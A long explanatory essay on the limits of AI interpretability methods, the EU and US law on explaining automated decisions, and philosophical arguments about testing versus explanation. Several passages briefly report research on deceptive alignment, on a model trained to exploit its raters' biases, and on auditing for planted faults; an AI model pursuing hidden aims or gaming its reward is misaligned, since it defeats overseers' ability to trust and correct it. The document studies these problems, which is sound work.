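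The method also works poorly on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for software that searches for passwords, disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the graph's nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. Safety auditors are especially interested in inputs like this.

A search that finds nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the search would find it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is still

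$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 7.7\%$$

Lindsey and colleagues give no numbers but similarly warn that their method would quite probably miss important computation, and that failing to find a problem should shift anyone's opinion only very modestly.

The features researchers find depend partly on the tool they use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", expecting to find a feature for saying that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features, so the list of a model's "parts" changes with how many features the researcher allows.

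It can also change by chance, because training a feature-finding tool involves random numbers, as training a model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists feature instability across seeds among the challenges and failure modes of sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. Retraining the model is another source of change, as with the hundred copies of BERT, so a finding about one copy may not hold for the next.

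### Several explanations for one behaviour

Suppose a smile detector has two internal parts, A and B. Each switches on exactly when the person is smiling, and the detector outputs "smiling" if either is on. A researcher who wants to know which part produces the labels might disable everything except one of them and check whether the labels stay the same. They do, whichever part is kept.

| Explanation | Gives the right labels | Predicts the effect of forcing A on | Predicts the effect of forcing B on |
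|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through an abstract version of this example. The explanations "A alone" and "B alone" are both incomplete and equally simple, so choosing the simplest one doesn't help, but further interventions do. If the researcher forces A on, the detector labels everyone as smiling, which "B alone" doesn't predict. Forcing B on rules out "A alone" in the same way.

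Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a large network will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and switching off an apparently important part may change nothing because another part compensates. The two routes from Dallas to Austin show that a commercial model can have more than one path to an answer. Many explanations therefore fit the same model, even though the researcher has all its weights. This is similar to underspecification, where many models fit the same scores.

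The interventions in published studies don't fully remove the doubt. Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. But they usually altered whole groups of features at once and reported results for the layers that gave the largest effect. Their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

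### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

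*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI. Saliency maps, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as an optional extra for a model card, can still look plausible after someone replaces a network's weights with random numbers. In untrained networks, sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features, and some methods for finding circuits also produce explanations. A random network has no mechanism for the task, so any explanation that describes such a mechanism must be false.

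The paper includes an experiment on BERT with film reviews. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a review is positive. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, and the probes for every layer of BERT did much better than guessing. They then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes for the trained model did not do significantly better than the probes for these copies at any layer.

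This result shows that probes of trained networks should be compared with probes of random networks, not with guessing. BERT's training may still have taught it something about sentiment, since the gap between trained and random networks tended to widen in later layers. In a similar test on parts of speech, every layer contained some of the information, but only the middle layers beat the random networks. Much of what a probe finds may already be present in the input words and still be detectable after they pass through random layers.

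**Statistical controls.** The paper proposes a simple test based on this comparison. The researcher calculates how well an explanation fits the trained model, $T_{obs}$, then applies the same method to *B* random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{obs}}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained model, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100 networks it is 1/101, or about 0.01. Other comparisons are narrower. Randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is only fitting noise. Several of these checks don't require retraining the model and take little enough compute to run on large models.

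Researchers should also state what behaviour they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured the fit. They should report how much the best explanation still gets wrong, and how much it varies with the seed, the data and the choice of method. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Much of the research on Haiku is exploratory, but a developer who puts such a finding in a system card is no longer using it to generate hypotheses.

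Passing the random-network test is only a minimum requirement. In the example with parts A and B, "A alone" would beat any number of random networks and still be incomplete.

Barez and colleagues also want higher standards, and their survey includes a common framework for judging mechanistic claims. They argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing different aims. But they write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures. The first open problem they list is when mechanistic understanding is necessary at all.

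### Models built to be readable

One response is to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models after the fact, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019. A model that adds up a few named terms is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from what the model does. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built works this way without losing accuracy.

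Unlike that model, which had named features to start from, a language model starts from words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) challenge the general assumption that forcing a language model to use human concepts would make it worse. They work at the company Guide Labs, where they built Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights.

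They first assembled a list of more than 33,000 concepts and used a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a concept module between the main network and the final step, which scores each possible token. In simplified form, the score for token *y* is

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_k c_k\,v_{k,y} + \text{remainder}$$

Here $c_k$ is how strongly the network has detected concept *k*, and $v_{k,y}$ is how much that concept favours the token. The remainder covers whatever the named concepts leave out. Because the score is a sum, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed, and can change the output by turning a concept up or down. The model can also link an output to related training data, which is relevant to how the model came to be as it is.

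Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own figures, and the model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

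The exact sum also explains only the model's final step. It shows how much the concept "medicine" raised a word's score, but not how the network detected medicine in the text. That network is still a transformer, the same general design as other language models. A large remainder would leave even the final step partly unexplained. Exact numbers also may not help everyone, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found with apartment prices.

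### Internal findings that a document could include now

Developers can already publish some internal findings, provided that they state the uncertainty with each one.

| Finding | Evidence to report | Uncertainty to state |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity contains information about a concept | Accuracy of a probe on the trained model and on random networks | The p-value; whether the model uses the information |
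| A feature affects the output | Change in output when researchers suppress or insert the feature | Number of prompts, confidence interval, strength of the intervention |
| The model takes certain steps on one type of prompt | Attribution graph and interventions | Share of prompts on which tracing failed; other explanations that fit |
| A search found no dangerous mechanism | What the researchers searched for, and how | How often the same search finds faults that someone has planted |

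Lindsey and colleagues' work on poetry shows what the second row might look like. Haiku wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active before the line began. The researchers tested whether such features affect what the model writes by inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" while it wrote 25 other poems. The line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases. If these cases were 50 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. A document should also state that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

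A strong enough intervention can force a model into a state it never reaches in normal use. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of opposites, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activity. The result is therefore evidence of what the features can do, but weaker evidence of what they ordinarily do.

Anthropic's figure for how often Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested a possible test belongs in the first row. It would be easier to interpret next to the rate at which the same measurement gives that signal in ordinary conversations.

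The last row is the hardest to fill in. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known biases in the systems that rate its answers. After this training, it often followed a requested poem with a second rhyme about the task. They found features related to these biases, and suppressing those features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. But this was a single planted fault that the researchers already knew about. To estimate how often a search misses a fault, a developer would need many models, some with planted faults, and searchers who didn't know which ones had them.

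## What the law counts as disclosure and as explanation

Companies that publish findings about a model's internals, or let auditors examine them, mostly do so by choice. Some laws require other disclosures, and they treat documenting a model and explaining a decision as separate duties. A regulator may be entitled to hundreds of pages about a credit-scoring model, but those pages need not discuss individual applicants. Someone denied credit based on the model may be entitled to a few sentences about her own case, which need not include how often the model is wrong.

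### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone.

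Dun & Bradstreet replied that the rest of the information was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law requires.

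On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A company must give this explanation even when its calculations are complicated.

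The duty falls on the credit agency, even though the phone operator was the one that refused, because of an earlier ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In December 2023, the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had listed what CK should receive, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers receive the same value. The Court of Justice did not rule on each item, but it held that a company can't satisfy the duty merely by handing over a formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

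Suppose, for illustration, that a lender gives an applicant points out of 100 for her occupation, her income and the time she has spent at her current address. It weights the three equally and accepts anyone who averages at least 50. An applicant gets 70, 45 and 20, so

$$\text{score} = \frac{70 + 45 + 20}{3} = 45$$

and the lender refuses her. Telling her that the factors have equal weight gives her no idea which one held her back. The formula tells her little more, unless she also knows how many points each answer earns. The lender could instead write that three years at her address, rather than one, would have earned her 35 points and brought her score up to 50. She can use that. If she has in fact lived there for four years, she knows which record to correct.

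The Court's suggestion is a causal explanation in Woodward's sense, and it answers the third of the five reader questions, why the model gave this output. The Court can't mean a mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense when it refers to a right to have "the mechanism" explained, because it rejects a full list of steps as too long. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing all of a model's workings could confuse people, which gives some support to the Court's objection.

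A lender can produce such a statement with simple queries, without looking inside its model. But it has to decide which change to report, since the applicant above would also have passed with 60 points for income instead of 45. The Court did not say which of these changes a company should choose, so a lender could pick the one that is easiest to defend.

A short explanation is also hard to check, which is why the expert had wanted CK to see so much. He had proposed giving her a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court only partly addressed this concern. CK can use her general right of access to check her own data and obtain the credit profile that the operator received. If that profile differs from the good score Dun & Bradstreet sent her, the company has to explain why. Because the ruling says "actually", a plausible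 account of a calculation the company didn't perform would not comply.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. A judge may therefore use a formula that CK never sees to check the short explanation she receives. The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over.

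### Four duties in the EU's AI Act

Most of the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern systems rather than individual decisions. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring and assessing people's credit, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it.

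The dates below reflect the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026.

| Duty | From whom, to whom | Applies from | Reader questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider to authorities | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | Purpose, performance, process; some of the mechanism |
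| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | Same dates | Purpose and performance; sometimes help with individual outputs |
| General-purpose model documentation (Article 53) | Model's provider to authorities, companies that build on the model and, in part, the public | 2 August 2025 | Purpose, performance and process |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Deployer to the affected person | 2 August 2026 on its face, but disputable | Why this decision, perhaps without why this output |

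Under Article 11, a provider has to write **technical documentation** before it sells the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents, including the intended purpose, the data, the test results and the accuracy for particular groups of people. The documentation covers the choices behind a system more fully than a model card does, because the provider must record its key design choices, its reasons for them and "what the system is designed to optimise for". For the American health-cost algorithm, an honest answer to that last item would have been "next year's spending", and that target explained most of the algorithm's bias.

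Annex IV also requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". This concerns how the system works, but a provider could probably meet the requirement by describing the network's design and training. Nobody can yet write out the steps a large network has learned, and the Act doesn't require it. Applicants such as CK have no right to the file, which is for authorities and for the outside bodies that certify some of the products before sale.

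**Instructions for deployers.** A bank that buys a credit model gets something closer to a model card. Article 13 of the Act requires instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The provider must also design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has none may have nothing to describe.

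Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which other companies build into their own products. Providers must document the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The EU's code of practice includes a form for both duties, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, the national authorities or those companies. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

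The public gets much less. A provider has to publish a summary of the content it used for training, which helps explain why the model turned out as it did. Article 53 doesn't require providers to publish test results, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's long system cards contain much more than the article requires them to make public.

Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duty is already enforceable for newer models. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, points out that the AI Office's full powers to investigate and impose sanctions began on 2 August 2026, even though the Omnibus delayed much else.

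Under Article 86, a person may ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III uses. It doesn't cover a model that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient usually couldn't use it to find out why a hospital's model had ranked her as low-risk.

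This right is wider than the GDPR's in that it also applies when a person makes the decision with a model's help. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan after looking at a credit score and the applicant's payslips. The bank could explain that the score was one of two factors, that it was below the bank's usual limit, and that the applicant's income was also low. This describes the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was low, which is probably what the applicant wants to know.

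The bank has done enough if Article 86 is read narrowly. A broader reading, which the Court's reasoning in CK's case would support, is that an explanation isn't "meaningful" unless it also explains the score. The GDPR may settle the matter for many applicants. If the employee nearly always follows the score, the score itself is an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and the applicant can ask the credit agency for an explanation. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

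The bank may also be unable to give the broader explanation if it bought the model from someone else. The bank then depends on what the provider put in the instructions, and perhaps on being able to rerun the model with changed data.

### When the European duties apply

The original AI Act would have applied the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which delays these rules, entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 11 and 13. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 for Annex I products.

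Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its face it kept the Act's general starting date and has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus delayed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until December 2027, and so has nothing to explain under Article 86. An applicant could answer that Annex III plainly lists credit scoring and that the legislators did not change Article 86's starting date.

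Even if the applicant is right, she may not know that she can ask. Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them, is part of the delayed chapter. The original Act also left out most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules began, until someone changed their design significantly. CK's right under the GDPR doesn't depend on when the AI Act's rules apply, or on whether her score came from anything that counts as AI.

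### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long given applicants who are refused credit the right to a statement of reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The circular also quotes the regulation's commentary, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

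A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It has to name factors, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way to choose them. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, and report the factors where she fell furthest short. Or it can compare her with the average for all applicants. The two methods can disagree, as they do for the invented applicant:

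| Points for | Occupation | Income | Time at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 70 | 30 |

Her largest shortfall is 25 points for time at her address if she is compared with people who barely passed, and 25 points for income if she is compared with all applicants. A lender that scores only three factors would probably list both. But the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so for a model with dozens of factors, the choice of method could determine which ones the applicant hears about.

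The notice addresses the same question as the explanation CK is due, but in less detail. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how much longer it needed to be. The applicant learns which factors counted against her but not what would have changed the result. That can still be enough for her to spot an error in her file, and the CFPB lists correcting mistakes among the notice's purposes, along with improving credit and preventing discrimination.

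Both of the commentary's methods assume that a score is a sum of points. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on occupation, so income has no fixed number of points to compare. A lender might estimate each factor's effect from a simpler stand-in model, as LIME does. If the stand-in is a poor copy, the notice could name factors that the real model hardly used, and so fail to describe what the lender actually scored. The law requires the stated reasons to be faithful to the model, but an applicant has no practical way to test whether they are.

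The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) stated that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The EU Court later took a similar view that complexity is no excuse. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with many of its other documents on credit discrimination law, as Steptoe's *CFPB withdraws guidance on immigrant fair lending* (2026) recounts. The CFPB's web page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now carries a notice that the content is archived.

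These circulars were the bureau's interpretation of the law, so withdrawing one doesn't repeal the statute or Regulation B. Lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removes only an official statement that a model's complexity can't excuse them from doing so.

None of this obliges a lender to publish a model card. A bank could send everyone it refuses a notice that fully complies with the law without revealing how often its model wrongly predicts that people will default. Even if the bank published all of its model's error rates, it would still have to give each refused applicant the reasons for her refusal.

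### Model cards for American hospitals

American regulators chose documentation as the form of disclosure for predictive tools in hospitals. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

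ONC's HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified software that includes a predictive tool to supply facts about the tool, called source attributes. The rule's definition of such a tool, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, so a sepsis score qualifies.

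HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of what developers must disclose about a tool. The list is similar to a model card and includes the tool's developer and funder, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to access a plain-language version from within the software. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

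Mintz describes the aim as letting users judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. The attributes cover the tool's purpose, how well it performs and some facts about how the developer built it. They don't explain why a particular patient got a high score or what happens inside the model, and patients don't receive them. Still, such a document could have helped buyers of Epic's sepsis model and of the health-cost algorithm, who needed to know exactly what the scores predicted.

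ONC has now repealed the requirement. HHS published the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), on 29 December 2025. ONC's fact sheet of the same name says the plan would "fully remove" the AI "model card" requirements. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports more than 6,400 public comments on the whole package. The American Hospital Association, whose members use the tools, asked ONC to keep these requirements as they were.

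The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out on 28 October 2026. ONC removed only 14 of the 34 certification criteria it had proposed to drop, but it went ahead with the change to model cards. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule removes the duties to supply source attributes, to let users see and modify them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) dates the change to 28 December 2026, so the old duties formally remain in force until then.

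ONC's case rests partly on cost and partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The reports are believable, since doctors have little time to read about training data while a patient waits, and the experiments with readers give no reason to expect that they would make better decisions if they did. But the reports come from the companies that had to produce the documents. Low use by doctors is also weak evidence about the people most likely to need the documents, who are the hospital staff who choose and test a model before any doctor sees its scores. The requirement had also applied for less than two years.

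In a letter on the American Academy of Family Physicians website (AAFP, 2026), a coalition of health groups had asked ONC not to remove the requirement without an alternative, and to collect and publish users' views on which facts they found useful. Developers could then have dropped the other facts.

Some obligations remain, and the National Law Review advises developers to check their customer contracts, anti-discrimination laws and, for some tools, the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules. ONC notes that dropping a certification requirement doesn't force companies to remove the feature from their software, so some hospitals may still see the information they see now. A hospital that wants to guarantee it gets this information for its next sepsis model will have to require it in the contract.

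## Whether users need an explanation if performance is well tested

A hospital writing its own contract for a sepsis model could ask the seller only for strong evidence that the model works on patients like its own. Several philosophers think this is usually enough, and that also insisting on an explanation could make patients worse off. Their critics reply that the hospital may later have to repair the model, defend one of its scores or use it in new conditions, and that test results don't prepare the hospital well for any of these.

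### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential case for relying on tests in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so a good trial of a treatment is often more dependable than the theory behind it.
2. Doctors are therefore right to use treatments that trials have shown to work, even when nobody knows how they work.
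3. A model that nobody can read is not very different in this respect from much of ordinary medicine.
4. Choosing a less accurate model exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
5. So regulators should judge a medical model by careful tests of the task it will do, and should not require every model to be explainable.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

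Medical history supports London's view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that they were wrong. Doctors also often can't say exactly what led them to a diagnosis. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods.

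Under London's standard, developers should test a model on several datasets, find the conditions in which its accuracy drops, and compare it with current care in trials that measure patient outcomes. They should then keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. Few of the published model cards that researchers have surveyed report testing close to this standard, so London's argument does not justify buying a model based on its score on held-out data.

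The claim about accuracy is the easiest to dispute. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that when data come as named, meaningful features, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model is an example. Patients lose nothing when a hospital chooses a readable model that is equally accurate, so in those cases London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" is unpersuasive. But Savulescu, Babic and Cohen point out that such models are hard to build for images and text, so a radiology department may have to choose between accuracy and readability.

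London also reads the asthma case differently. He thinks the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that developers should define the task precisely and test the model on it, whether or not anyone can read the model. This is fair, but it relies on somebody noticing, before a trial begins, that deciding whom to send home is a different task. If nobody had noticed, the trial would have revealed the fault by sending asthmatic patients home, whereas a readable rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk.

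### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They write about computer simulations, such as those of epidemics, and Durán later extended the argument to algorithms more generally. They adapt an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who illustrates it with coffee. If a reliable machine makes you a good espresso, your next cup will probably be good too, which you couldn't expect if a bad machine had got lucky. Their version, computational reliabilism, can be set out like this:

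1. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. No human can check every step of a large simulation, so checking the steps can't be what justifies believing its results.
3. Researchers can show in other ways that a simulation is reliable.
4. So they can be justified in believing its results without checking its steps.

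Durán and Formanek name four ways to show reliability. Researchers can verify that the code correctly implements a mathematical model, and validate the results against measurements. They can also do a robustness analysis, which checks whether several different models share a result. For example, two simulations of a flu epidemic, built on different principles, agreed closely on when it would peak, although one had 5–10% more of the population infected. Researchers can also draw on the past successes and failures of the techniques they use, and on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for trusting these four methods, and admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

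The checks are less helpful for trained models. A physics simulation is supposed to solve known equations, so programmers can compare the code with them. Nobody has written down the rule a smile detector should follow, so programmers can verify the code that trains it but not the rule it learns. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they have learned from the same data, because they can share errors, as the hundred copies of BERT did. Trust in a trained model therefore has to depend mainly on validation, which is only as good as the match between the test and the model's eventual use.

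Reliabilism also does not imply that black-box access is enough. Verification requires the code, and robustness analysis, as Durán and Formanek describe it, includes finding the structure inside the models that produces their shared result. A hospital that followed their advice would need much more from a seller than a table of scores.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different problem, that of rare but serious errors. Suppose a face recognition system nearly always identifies the right suspect, then names an innocent person. The error barely changes the system's accuracy, but Humphreys thinks it may be bad enough for us to stop calling the system reliable. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. One can also answer it by separating what the police may believe from what they may do. Let *p* be the chance that a match is right, *B* the benefit of arresting the right person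 and *L* the harm of arresting the wrong one. Arresting someone on the match alone is worthwhile only if

$$pB > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If a wrongful arrest does 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* must be above 99.9%. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the police could reasonably believe they had the right person but shouldn't make an arrest without more evidence. That evidence could be an alibi check or a fingerprint, and it needn't explain how the system found the match.

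Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying their reliance on a model or preventing discrimination. If they can achieve those aims in other ways, then in her view making interpretability the goal only narrows the search for solutions. The study of the health-cost algorithm partly supports her, because the researchers needed to know what the algorithm predicted but not how it combined its inputs. Her argument applies only to aims that can be achieved without interpretability, so it has to be assessed separately for each aim.

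### New conditions, repairs and appeals

A drug trial supports giving the drug to similar patients, and a test of a model likewise supports using it in similar conditions. Some differences between the test and a hospital are easy to allow for. Let $s_g$ be the share of patients in group *g* in the test and $a_g$ the model's accuracy on them, and let $s'_g$ and $a'_g$ be the same quantities at the hospital. The change in overall accuracy is

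$$\underbrace{\sum_g (s'_g - s_g)\,a_g}_{\text{different mix of patients}} + \underbrace{\sum_g s'_g\,(a'_g - a_g)}_{\text{different accuracy within groups}}$$

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on patients under 65 and 70% accurate on older patients, and was tested on equal numbers of each, for an average of 80%. A hospital where 80% of patients are in the older group can calculate from these figures that it should expect 74% accuracy. But if its scanners produce images that lower the accuracy on older patients to 60%, overall accuracy will be 66%, which the hospital could not have predicted from the original results.

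Models are more prone to this problem than drugs, because a model's inputs depend on local equipment, record-keeping and habits, while a lithium tablet is much the same in every hospital. London replies that hospitals should use a model only for tasks and settings in which it has been tested. He could add that theory is often no better a guide to new conditions, as the mastectomies showed. Still, even someone who trusts only tests has a use for causal knowledge, because knowing what a model relies on helps testers choose which conditions to try.

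Sometimes testing can't show whether a model performs well. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. They have considered using neural networks to choose which ones to keep. If a network discarded a kind of collision that nobody had seen before, it would also discard the evidence of its mistake. The physicists could test the network on known kinds of collision, but they most hope to find new ones.

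An engineer repairing a model wants to know what causes its scores, because otherwise she may fix only the cases she happened to test. The causes of a score can differ from the causes of an illness, and London fears that readable models will tempt people to confuse the two. One model of hospital readmissions, for example, linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk. Someone who knows this can explain a patient's score but hasn't learned how to keep the patient out of hospital, because the negative result presumably doesn't make anyone ill.

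Someone who contests a refused loan gains little from hearing that the lender's model is right 95% of the time, because she believes her case is among the other 5%. She needs to know what the decision depended on. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that it is broadly right to give people explanations they can understand, even if these are incomplete and don't match how the network computes its answers.

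Savulescu and colleagues object to explanations that a separate program produces after the decision. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which would justify the act. These programs are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. For instance, a lender's model might reject an applicant because of her postcode, while the explaining program cites her income. A low income might well justify a refusal, but if she appealed by proving how much she earns, she would not be addressing the postcode that led to her rejection.

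Krishnan's argument suggests a way around the problem. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020) similarly proposes that designers build systems that let people engage with decisions and challenge them. If the applicant could send her payslips to an employee who decided the case again from the beginning, she might not need to know why the model had refused her. This helps only if the employee is free to ignore the score, and it doesn't help later applicants whom the model refuses for the same bad reason.

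### Three kinds of transparency

People disagree partly because they want to know different things about a system. Creel separates three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and input data used.

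A system can be well understood or correct in one respect but not in others. A researcher can trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to a photograph and still not know what rule the network is following. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data even when the program is correct.

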